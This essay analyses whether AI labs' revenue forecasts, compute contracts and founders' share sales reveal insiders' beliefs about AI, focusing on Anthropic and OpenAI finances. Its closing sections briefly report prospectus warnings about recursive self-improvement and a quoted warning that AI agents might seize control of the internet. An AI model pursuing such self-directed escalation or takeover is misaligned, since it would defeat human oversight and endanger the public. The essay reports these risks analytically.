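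An outsider would also need to know how accurate the lab's internal forecasts have been. Suppose the lab gave its board a sales forecast of $60 billion and gave investors one of $70 billion. If sales had beaten the board's forecasts by 15% on average over the previous two years, managers who knew this would expect about $69 billion, close to the figure they gave investors. If sales had usually matched the board's forecasts, the $10 billion difference would suggest that managers had raised the figure for investors.

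A message in which an executive gave their own estimate would need less interpretation than Theranos's two spreadsheets, which were both for outsiders. For example, if a finance chief emailed the chief executive "we won't get to $70 billion" the day before they presented that number to investors, the email would show what at least one of them believed.

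## Do the labs spend and sell shares as if they believed their targets?

The labs' spending shows that they expect revenue to grow a lot, but not necessarily enough to hit their targets. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $900 billion, mostly for computing. On a rough calculation, it could pay nearly everything due by the end of 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing now, though it would lose heavily. Its founders' share sales in November are weak evidence of what they believe, because each sold only about 1.4% of their shares.

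### How an action can reveal a belief

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how people can learn from an action what they couldn't learn from words. In his model, employers can't tell which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, and employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to anyone without. Suppose the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 in wages for a productive worker and 1.5 for an unproductive one. The productive worker gets the degree because it leaves them with 1.25 instead of 1. The unproductive worker doesn't, because it would leave them with 0.5. Employers can then trust the degree as a sign of productivity even if it taught the worker nothing.

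A contract to buy computing can work the same way. Suppose a lab signs a $100 billion contract that it can't cancel. A lab that expects plenty of customers expects to use everything it pays for, while one that privately expects to use only 40% of the capacity expects to waste $60 billion. If signing impresses investors enough to make the owners $30 billion richer, only the hopeful lab signs. But if suppliers and lenders would absorb $40 billion of the waste, the doubtful lab's owners would lose only $20 billion, so they would sign too, and the contract would tell investors nothing about what the lab expects.

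Labs buy computing mainly to train models and serve customers. A computing contract is therefore better evidence of what managers expect than a slide in a pitch, provided the lab can't easily cancel it and the lab's owners would bear most of the loss.

### What Anthropic has signed

The totals published for Anthropic's commitments in autumn 2026 range from $441 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because they count different things.

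| Total | Document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Contracts with six partners |
| Up to $750 billion | Draft reported in October | Also newer partners, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $630 billion | Public filing, 26 October | Service contracts and equipment leases |
| $441 billion | Same filing | The 70% of that $630 billion that Anthropic can't cancel |
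| $895.4 billion | Amendment, 2 November | Purchase and lease commitments of every kind |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment, 10 November | The same, updated |

The $518 billion and the $441 billion measure different things. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of the $518 billion, or roughly $414 billion, however little computing it used. The $441 billion that Tully took from the public filing a month later is comparable to that $414 billion, so the amount Anthropic was obliged to pay had grown slightly.

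Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down the $750 billion. The capacity still under negotiation may be the extra Google chips for 2028 to 2031. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts these chips at $125 billion to $150 billion and says Anthropic left them out of its table of obligations.

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments is the largest total and also covers the longest period. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

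Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in June they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future sales.

### How much Anthropic could cancel, defer or resell

The terms differ a lot between suppliers. The figures below come from Sean, Almazora and Fried.

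| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays Google the difference |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays Amazon the difference |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It still owes the minimum, but can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
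| Chip leases linked to Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in the September draft | Several years | It can't cancel unless the other side defaults |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated. That leaves about $682 billion that is unconditional and cannot be terminated.

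Even the $213.8 billion overstates Anthropic's freedom to back out, since some of the exits depend on a supplier failing. For example, Anthropic is released from $34.9 billion of its contract with Lambda, a cloud company, if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. That exit wouldn't help Anthropic if its own customers had stopped buying but Lambda delivered on time.

The SpaceX contracts do let Anthropic leave if sales are weak. It can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, so it could be out of both by the end of May 2027. It would then pay SpaceX at most $22 billion from November 2026, at no more than about $3.1 billion a month, instead of $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, quote Elon Musk as saying in May 2026 that SpaceX had asked for the short term and Anthropic had not, so the short notice period may not be a sign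 that Anthropic doubted its own growth.

In some data centres, Anthropic also secures the building and power early but waits to commit to the chips until it has a better idea of how many it needs. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully, so waiting leaves most of the spending uncommitted.

A lab can resell spare computing capacity when the market is good. SpaceX built capacity for its own AI models and then rented some of it to Anthropic, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026). But a lab with too few customers would probably have to sell in a bad market, because other labs would be short of customers too.

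### What revenue the contracts need

Anthropic's contracts would show that it believes its 2028 forecast if they would ruin the company unless the forecast came true. A rough calculation for October 2026 to December 2030 suggests they wouldn't ruin it. The calculation assumes that quarterly revenue stays at its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion for all 17 quarters, and that quarterly costs other than computing stay at about $5.7 billion, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge.

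| October 2026 to December 2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Contracted spending, mostly computing | 452 |
| Other costs | 96 |
| Revenue with no growth | 288 |
| Shortfall | 260 |
| Cash available after the IPO | About 250 |

The last line combines the $131.9 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September with nearly $118 billion that it then raised by selling shares to the public, its banks and its partners. With no growth, Anthropic would run short of money only towards the end of 2030. If the contracted total includes the SpaceX deals, as it appears to, leaving them early would save about $100 billion. Anthropic could then pay its bills until 2031 even if revenue fell by nearly a third and stayed there.

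The calculation ignores taxes, interest and any further contracts, and about $450 billion more would fall due after 2030. Anthropic also signed most of the contracts before it had the IPO money, so its managers were relying partly on investors.

Anthropic needs more revenue to cover its costs than to avoid bankruptcy. Paying the $548 billion of costs out of sales would take average revenue of about $129 billion a year over the period, almost twice its third-quarter pace. In practice it needs more, because some of its other costs will rise with sales. Managers who didn't intend to lose money must therefore have expected revenue to at least double. That rules out the most cynical reading, in which they privately think growth is nearly over. They could still expect either $195 billion in 2028 or something closer to $140 billion.

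### Why Amodei buys less computing than he might need

Amodei has explained why Anthropic's spending should lag behind his hopes. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if AI as capable as people was imminent. Amodei answered that a lab has to reserve a data centre one to two years before it knows what its customers will spend.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in two years, so Amodei could in theory have ordered $1 trillion of computing per year, starting at the end of 2027. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill.

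He admitted that part of him wondered whether the tenfold growth would continue. Anthropic's purchases alone don't reveal that hope, and he would stake less money on it than someone would assume from his words alone.

In December 2025 Amodei gave a more exact version of the rule. According to EconoTimes, he said that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one that he thought revenue had about a 90% chance of beating. This can be a sensible rule for somebody who expects far more. A unit of computing bought at that level has a 90% chance of being needed and a 10% chance of going to waste. A lab should stop buying there only if:

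0.9 × cost of lacking a unit it needs = 0.1 × cost of wasting one

Wasting a unit of computing must then hurt the lab nine times as much as lacking one. If the two hurt equally, the lab should buy enough for its median forecast. A ratio of nine is plausible if buying too much computing would bankrupt the lab, while buying too little would lose it some customers to a rival.

If Anthropic still follows this rule, its contracts are evidence of its managers' pessimistic case, and their median expectation must be higher. The cash calculation is consistent with this, because the company could survive even very disappointing sales. Anthropic has also paid for its caution, spending $5.0 billion on the costly short-notice computing behind its third-quarter loss.

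Talking about caution can also be a way to attract investors. Amodei was competing with OpenAI for them, and The Decoder interpreted his remarks as suggesting that OpenAI didn't really understand the risks it was taking. But he was also telling investors that he wouldn't bet the company on his highest hopes, and it would be odd for a manager who only wanted a higher valuation to make that up.

### OpenAI's smaller plan

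OpenAI said in 2025 that it had committed to spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure in the coming years. In February 2026 it was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, Ghaffary reported. The Next Web treated this as a cut of more than half.

OpenAI's $600 billion spending figure may be a much smaller cut from $1.4 trillion than it appears, or no cut at all. Altman had written in November 2025 that the $1.4 trillion covered about eight years. If OpenAI's spending rose by 23% a year from 2026 and totaled $600 billion by the end of 2030, the total would reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2033.

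If OpenAI did cut its spending plan, the cut seems at odds with its revenue forecasts, which it was raising at about the same time. A lab that expected more customers would normally want more computing to serve them. A manager who was losing confidence might well reduce the spending to save money but keep the forecast, since keeping it costs nothing. But managers could also have found cheaper computing, or learned that suppliers couldn't build so much so quickly. Investors who disliked the larger spending plan may also have pressed for the cut.

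If OpenAI could drop $800 billion in compute commitments without paying heavily to get out, it was never obliged to spend most of that money. A huge compute commitment may only be another target, and outsiders should give it about as much weight as a revenue forecast until they know the terms.

Some of the remaining $600 billion is more firmly committed. The Next Web describes a $300 billion, five-year partnership with the cloud company Oracle and about $22 billion of contracts with CoreWeave. OpenAI's forecasts in early 2026 implied revenue of about $680 billion from 2026 to 2030, so spending $600 billion on computing would take 88% of it. If revenue came in 12% below forecast, computing would take all of it, leaving none to pay staff. Given these numbers, Friar's reported worry about paying for future contracts makes sense.

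So OpenAI's plan depends more on its forecasts than Anthropic's contracts do on Anthropic's. If OpenAI's managers couldn't back out of the spending and would bear the losses themselves, their decision to go ahead would be strong evidence that they believed the forecasts.

### When an unlikely bet is worth making

People who can lose only a limited amount may gamble on an outcome they think unlikely. Suppose a lab's contracts bring its owners $400 billion if demand arrives and cost them $100 billion if it doesn't. With a probability *p* of success, the owners gain on average when:

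400*p* > 100(1 − *p*), or *p* > 20%

Suppose that failure also costs suppliers and lenders $500 billion. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the bet pays only when 400*p* > 600(1 − *p*), or *p* > 60%. Managers who see a 30% chance of success would sign the contracts to benefit the owners, although the bet loses money overall. They might then show investors the revenue that success would bring, and outsiders who looked at the contracts would wrongly conclude that the managers expected that revenue.

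Others do bear part of the risk in Anthropic's case. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders.

Broadcom also lends Anthropic money to pay rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Such a loan makes it easier for Anthropic to start a long-term bet, but increases its losses if the bet fails.

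Some suppliers also invest in a lab to win its business. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. A lab's managers might sign a contract like that partly to get the investment.

Even so, limited losses don't explain Anthropic's behaviour very well, because the gambling argument works best for a company with little left to lose. Anthropic's suppliers would go unpaid only after it had used up about $250 billion of cash, which belongs to its shareholders. The IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and shareholders would lose most of that before Broadcom lost anything.

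It applies better to OpenAI, which relies more on money it has yet to raise. When the Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed internal goals, Oracle's shares fell 7.7%. Oracle's shareholders evidently thought they would bear some of the cost if OpenAI couldn't pay.

However, one term in Anthropic's agreements lets Google tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets, Rijo reports, which makes it more expensive to be wrong. Managers who could lose money by missing a target have good reason to agree only to one they expect to reach. Such a target is therefore better evidence of their beliefs than a forecast that bankers use to price shares.

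### What Anthropic's founders sold

Executives' sales of their own shares could be better evidence than company spending, because the money is theirs. Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO at $83, for about $280 million. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) notes that the first public buyers paid $111.50 and had lost 27% by 24 November, when the shares closed at $81.91. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggests that the founders "saw the writing on the wall", but concedes that nobody can determine their motives.

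Anthropic's seven co-founders seem to have chosen how many shares to sell in the IPO by deciding how much cash each of them wanted and dividing by the expected price. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, which come to almost exactly $250 million at $74, the midpoint of the $70 to $78 range at which Anthropic's banks were marketing the shares before the IPO. Seven people acting on their own views of the company are unlikely to have picked the same number. 凤凰网's *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (2026) reports that the planned sale was about 1.4% of each founder's holding.

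The founders also didn't sell more when they had the chance. The day before pricing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed 801 million shares to be sold by the company and a combined 23.6 million by the founders. Demand was strong, and the company raised its own part to 956 million at the higher price, but the founders' part didn't change (Anthropic, 2026). Founders who thought the shares were badly overpriced would have wanted to sell more too, though doing so might have alarmed buyers.

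Each founder still owns roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Anyone with that much in a single company has an ordinary reason to sell some, since $280 million in other investments keeps a family rich whatever happens to AI. Taxes are another ordinary reason. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each founder's count included 639,500 shares due to vest within 60 days. American tax law treats such shares as pay when they vest, so at $83 a share, each founder would have about $53 million of extra income and might owe around half of it in tax. That tax would account for only about a tenth of the sale.

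The sale looks larger when compared with what the founders plan to keep. They have said they intend to give away 80% of their shares, although 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026) notes that the pledge isn't binding. A founder with a $20 billion stake would keep $4 billion, and $280 million is 7% of that. The sale is still modest, but it makes the founders' personal wealth less dependent on Anthropic's success. Having $280 million set aside also makes it easier for a founder to take bigger risks with the company.

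### Reading belief from what executives keep

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate developed a systematic way to infer chief executives' beliefs from how they handle their stock options, using data on 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Chief executives often receive options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. Suppose an executive can buy at $50 and the shares reach $90. Exercising the options and selling the shares secures a gain of $40 per share. Waiting might bring more, but the executive's job and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person wouldn't wait long.

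In one of their measures, Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly kept five-year-old options even though the share price had risen at least 67% above the options' exercise price. On average, these executives earned no more by waiting than they would have by cashing out and buying a market index fund, which suggests that they were sincerely too optimistic rather than acting on good inside information. Their companies' investment also rose and fell more with the cash available, as Malmendier and Tate had expected of managers who think that their projects are excellent and that outside investors undervalue their shares.

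The method works only if executives are free to sell. Until now Anthropic's founders mostly haven't been, so the fact that they kept nearly 99% of their shares is only weak evidence of confidence. Lock-up agreements also prevent insiders from selling for a time after an IPO, and The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual.

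The founders' choices in 2027 will be stronger evidence of what they believe. Tangermann reports that they can sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. At the IPO price that is nearly $6 billion each, far more than anyone needs for tax or a comfortable life. Founders at other companies often keep shares to keep control, but Anthropic's founders get their voting majority from a single special share with no economic value, so they could sell ordinary shares without losing it. If they keep those shares anyway, it will be harder to find an explanation other than optimism or their plans to give the shares away.

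Staff had more freedom to sell from the start. On the first day of trading, employees, former employees, and non-founder directors and officers could together sell up to about 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the IPO price. That limit was 10% of the group's holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares become available for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion after the company reports its 2026 results, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

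Outsiders will learn about only some of these sales. Senior executives and directors of American listed companies must report their trades within two business days, but ordinary staff needn't report theirs. Staff sales would also be hard to interpret. An engineer with most of her savings in one company should probably sell some shares even if she expects the price to double, and many employees have waited years for the money to buy a house. If staff sold the full 10%, that would be weak evidence that they doubt the targets. It would be more worrying if senior executives kept selling everything they were allowed to, especially if they stopped when the price fell and resumed when it rose.

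OpenAI's staff have also been able to sell shares, but only in sales the company arranged. CNBC reported in October 2025 that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion, less than the $10.3 billion OpenAI had authorised. Staff who thought the valuation was absurd would presumably have sold as much as they could. Those who kept their shares did well, since investors were buying at a valuation of $1.25 trillion a year later.

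We can't infer much about what Altman expects from his holdings. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the company's restructuring in October 2025 didn't give him any. Without shares, he had no direct financial reason to exaggerate a forecast and no stake that would lose value if the forecast proved wrong.

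## What do the targets reveal about what insiders expect AI to be able to do?

Revenue targets reveal little about what insiders expect AI to be able to do, because people with very different beliefs about the technology can expect the same revenue. To infer those beliefs from a target, an outsider has to estimate how much revenue the managers really expect, and then what AI would have to do to earn it. Strategic bias affects only the first estimate. Most of the uncertainty is in the second, and would remain even if every lab gave investors its honest revenue forecast.

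### From the stated figure to the believed one

The relation between the two figures is:

stated revenue = believed revenue × (1 + strategic bias)

Suppose a lab tells investors to expect $200 billion:

| Strategic bias | Revenue the managers believe in |
|---|---|
| −20% | $250 billion |
| 0% | $200 billion |
| 25% | $160 billion |
| 50% | $133 billion |
| 100% | $100 billion |

If the bias is between 0% and 100%, managers therefore believe revenue will be between $100 billion and $200 billion. A much wider range would be hard to justify. Some start-ups' forecasts have overshot by more than 100%, but part of that was sincere optimism, which an outsider shouldn't subtract when estimating what managers believe.

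For example, managers might expect $160 billion in sales, state a target of $200 billion, and then sell only $128 billion. The target would be 56% above actual sales but only 25% above what the managers expected, and only that 25% would be strategic bias. An investor predicting sales should correct for the full 56%, while someone estimating what the managers believed should correct only for the 25%. The discounts that suit investors are therefore too large for estimating beliefs.

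Targets can also understate what insiders expect. Anthropic has so far sold more than it forecast, and if it deliberately chooses forecasts it can beat, its managers expect more revenue than they tell investors.

### From expected revenue to expected capability

A lab's revenue depends on much more than how good its AI is. One simple way to break it down is:

revenue = yearly value of the work AI could do × share of that work customers give it × price per dollar of work × the lab's market share

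Imagine that a lab's sales director and research director both expect revenue of $160 billion in 2028:

| | Sales director | Research director |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work AI could do | $2 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Share customers give it | 50% | 25% |
| Price per dollar of work | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Lab's market share | 40% | 20% |
| Lab's revenue | $160 billion | $160 billion |

The sales director and the research director would approve the same forecast, although the research director expects AI to be capable of 16 times as much work. The sales director thinks AI will be a more reliable version of what customers can already buy, that businesses will adopt it quickly, and that few rivals will match it. The research director thinks AI will be able to do nearly anything people do at a computer, but that companies will take years to reorganise around it and competition will push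 prices down.

If an outsider finds both sets of assumptions plausible and allows for a strategic bias of 0% to 100%, they can infer only that the managers behind a $200 billion target expect AI to be able to do work worth between $1.25 trillion and $40 trillion. Proof that the managers were completely sincere would raise the bottom of that range to $2.5 trillion and leave the top unchanged.

Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much computing it would need (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). If a lab expects to be short of chips, its revenue forecast may reflect how many customers it can serve rather than how useful they would find the product.

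The sales director's view is enough to support Anthropic's forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about four times its likely 2026 revenue. According to Fried, half of the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. If they spent four times as much, it would still be less than 0.4%. You and Bye argue that if the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and AI then stops improving, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry as more customers adopt it. A manager could therefore believe the 2028 forecast without expecting AI to improve after 2027.

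A lab can also expect more revenue for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI will be in general. It might expect a rival to do badly, or its customers to keep paying premium prices while cheaper models improve. Some of its revenue may also come from competitors. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and that some experts think many of them were using Claude's answers to train other models.

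A much higher target would reveal more. Even on the sales director's assumptions, a lab could sell $2 trillion of AI a year only if AI could do $25 trillion of work. None of the labs' leaked forecasts comes close to $2 trillion. If managers sincerely expect $200 billion, they don't think customers are about to lose interest in AI, but they may still expect it to surpass people at almost everything.

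### Why a target can understate what managers believe

Outsiders probably can't infer from a lab's revenue target how likely its managers think AI is to transform the economy. A finance team has to build its forecast from things it can estimate, such as the number of customers and how much each will spend. It has no good way to estimate revenue in a world where AI does most of the research that improves AI. Suppose managers see a 90% chance of an ordinary future with revenue of $150 billion, and a 10% chance of a transformed economy in which the lab sells $1.5 trillion. Their average expectation is $285 billion, but the finance team would probably show investors the $150 billion. It would show them the same figure if managers put the chance of transformation at 1% or 40%.

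Investors might also reject a forecast that included the transformed economy. Amodei has said publicly that growth at Anthropic's past rate would take its revenue to $1 trillion within two years. A fund manager who saw that number in a financial model might well stop trusting the rest of it, including the figures for next year. So even lab executives who thought $1 trillion quite likely would have a fundraising reason to leave it out.

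More capable AI might not bring in more revenue, because a lab or a government might decide that a very powerful model is too dangerous to sell. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Amodei has called on AI developers to release new capabilities more slowly. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks. It also reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, an outcome that revenue forecasts presumably exclude.

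### Evidence that says more than the total

A revenue target is evidence of what insiders believe only to the extent that their beliefs affect how likely they are to present it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's managers expect transformative AI by 2028. The outsider also thinks the managers would have a 50% chance of showing investors a target of about $200 billion if they expect it, and a 40% chance if they don't. Seeing that target should raise the outsider's estimate to only 35%.

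Suppose the lab also projects that two-thirds of the revenue will come from AI that does whole jobs by itself. If managers who expect transformative AI have a 60% chance of presenting such a breakdown, and other managers have a 10% chance, the breakdown alone would raise the estimated probability that this lab's managers expect transformative AI from 30% to 72%.

Breaking revenue targets down by product can show expectations that the totals hide. In early 2025, OpenAI forecast $54 billion in revenue for 2027, with about $10 billion, less than a fifth, coming from agents. Later that year it cut $26 billion from its longer-term forecast for agents while raising its total forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2029. OpenAI's managers had lowered their revenue expectations for the product that depended most on AI working alone, even though the higher totals could look like growing optimism about AI. The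 cut may also reflect a change in packaging, if they had decided to include agents in ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

OpenAI's forecast of more than $280 billion for 2030 is hard to interpret without a similar breakdown. Ghaffary connects it to strong subscription sales and mentions advertising as a possible new source of revenue. Advertising revenue depends mainly on how many people use ChatGPT and for how long, so earning it would require much less capable AI than earning the same amount from agents that replace employees.

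Even a revenue breakdown may reveal little about what insiders expect AI to do if it sorts revenue by how customers pay. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's S-1, reports that customers paying by use accounted for 83% of the company's 2025 revenue. Those customers could have been running an agent that programmed for hours or summarising emails. A line for unnamed "new products" would also be ambiguous. Managers might have included it because research results made them confident in such products, or because they needed another $30 billion to reach a total they had already chosen.

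It would also help to know why a lab revised its forecast, because its managers may have changed their minds about adoption (they now expect more companies to buy the same product) or about capability (they now expect customers to hand month-long projects to AI). Reports of Anthropic's higher forecast for 2028 didn't include the reasons. Since its sales had grown even faster than the forecast, its managers could have raised it without becoming any more optimistic about AI.

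Managers who think AI might transform the economy should see some chance of enormous revenue, so the range of their forecasts can reveal more about their beliefs than the midpoint. In Anthropic's forecasts from February 2025, revenue grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2025 and 2027 in the base case and about threefold in the upside case. Revenue had recently been growing tenfold a year, so even in the upside case growth slowed sharply after 2025. Either Anthropic's managers didn't expect AI progress to produce enormous revenue by 2027, or they left that possibility out of the scenarios they showed investors.

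### Analysts who infer capability from revenue

In 2025 the forecasting firm FutureSearch tried to work out what OpenAI's products would have to do for its annualised revenue to reach nearly $100 billion by mid-2027. It wanted to know whether a lab could afford the events in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company builds AI that speeds up the company's research. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* concludes that agents would have to bring in about two-thirds of the revenue, with their share growing from $0.5 billion a year to $62.6 billion. It defines agents as AI that can do entire jobs, or major parts of them, with little human oversight.

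OpenAI's total revenue has kept up with this scenario so far. Steady growth from $7 billion in early 2025 to nearly $100 billion in mid-2027 would reach roughly $40 billion in August 2026 and $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI's run rate was close to those figures on both dates, although it was flat over the last two months.

It is less clear that the money came from AI doing entire jobs. Coding agents seem to have driven much of the labs' growth in 2026, as FutureSearch would have expected. But FutureSearch didn't expect developers' direct access to models, which is typically billed by use, to be a major source of growth. Yet Anthropic reached a run rate of $65 billion by July with a business that charges largely by use. A programmer who uses a coding agent all day may pay the same amount as a company that replaces the programmer with one, so we can't tell from revenue alone which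 of them is the typical customer.

In *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, the technology blogger John Gruber (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion from the company's leaked draft prospectus. He argued that the share sale made sense only for people who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to build a "godlike" superintelligence. He did not share that belief and compared it to expecting the rapture.

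The numbers don't support Gruber's argument. The buyer in the earlier example, who paid the IPO price and wanted a 20% annual return, needed Anthropic to sell about $216 billion of AI in 2028. That is ambitious, but it is less than 15% of the nearly $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on software each year, according to an analyst Fried quotes. When Gruber was writing, investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion, which would raise the requirement to $288 billion, still less than 20% of that spending. He also dismissed the idea that Anthropic was profitable, but its public filing a month later showed an operating profit for the second quarter.

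You and Bye look at revenue the labs have already earned, which avoids strategic bias. They calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, AI companies' sales would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. They argue that growth must slow within six years unless AI reshapes the entire economy, so each further year of tripling is evidence that it will.

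They also give the main objection to reading too much into the recent growth, which is that it may have come from customers catching up with one breakthrough, when coding agents became good enough for everyday work in late 2025. If so, sales would level off until AI passed another threshold, perhaps by handling large projects or automating office work outside programming. The evidence since August is mixed. OpenAI's run rate stalled in the autumn, and Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

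Anthropic's own 2028 forecast is more consistent with the slowdown You and Bye describe, because meeting it requires no more than a doubling of revenue each year. Anthropic's statements about the technology suggest that insiders do not expect AI to start behaving like a more normal industry, although the target would imply that they do if it were a complete statement of their beliefs.

### What Anthropic tells investors about advanced AI

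Anthropic's draft prospectus described AI as likely to change the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet, Reuters reported. The founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's IPO website told investors that AI "could" greatly increase economic growth if people managed it well. These statements are too vague to test. Someone who expected AI to take forty years to become as important as electricity could have written all of them.

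The risk factors are more specific. Nolan quotes Anthropic as writing that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had already reported in a June blog post for the company that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Favaro and Clark thought this was leading towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

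Anthropic went further in the amended S-1 it filed on 2 November, writing that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) and 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) both report the company's statement that no current model had crossed that threshold. 凤凰网 translates a passage in which Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models. The company also admitted that it had once noticed a large increase in the speed of its own research only after it had happened.

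This statement reveals more about what insiders expect from AI than the $200 billion target does, because it is directly about the technology. It also includes a factual claim that investors could challenge in court. If Anthropic had no internal measurements pointing to the threshold, the statement would contain a false claim of fact as well as a doubtful opinion.

凤凰网 also gives the sceptics' reply that an S-1 is partly an advertisement, and that a company might exaggerate how close it is to self-improving AI to excite investors. That is possible, but a company writing an advertisement would probably not admit that it had overlooked a change in its own laboratory. A more serious objection is that lawyers encourage companies to warn about anything that might happen, so "we may soon" reach a threshold could mean that managers think it 80% likely within months, or 10% likely and worth mentioning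 in case somebody sues.

Readers of the S-1 disagree about how candidly Anthropic stated its beliefs. Mills called the filing unusually candid and its risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger considerably and was trying to sound like a normal company. Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills compared the filing with those of other companies, and Mowshowitz compared it with what he already knew about Anthropic. A warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary in a prospectus, but it is milder than a chief executive's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of human extinction.

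Mowshowitz also concluded that recursive self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the 2028 forecast may depend on a capability that no current model has. But Anthropic could need self-improving AI just to keep its market share while prices fall, as the research director in the earlier example might expect. In that case, the forecast could assume a very large advance in AI but only ordinary revenue growth.

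In September, Ortutay reports, Amodei warned that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. A month earlier, Reuters had published a revenue forecast that Anthropic could meet by growing about 15% a quarter. Amodei could sincerely believe both if he expects such systems to be hard to sell safely or customers to be slow to adopt them. Or the forecast could cover only the future that Anthropic's finance team knows how to model. Researchers and finance staff may also disagree, and Nolan notes that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk within its own organisation.

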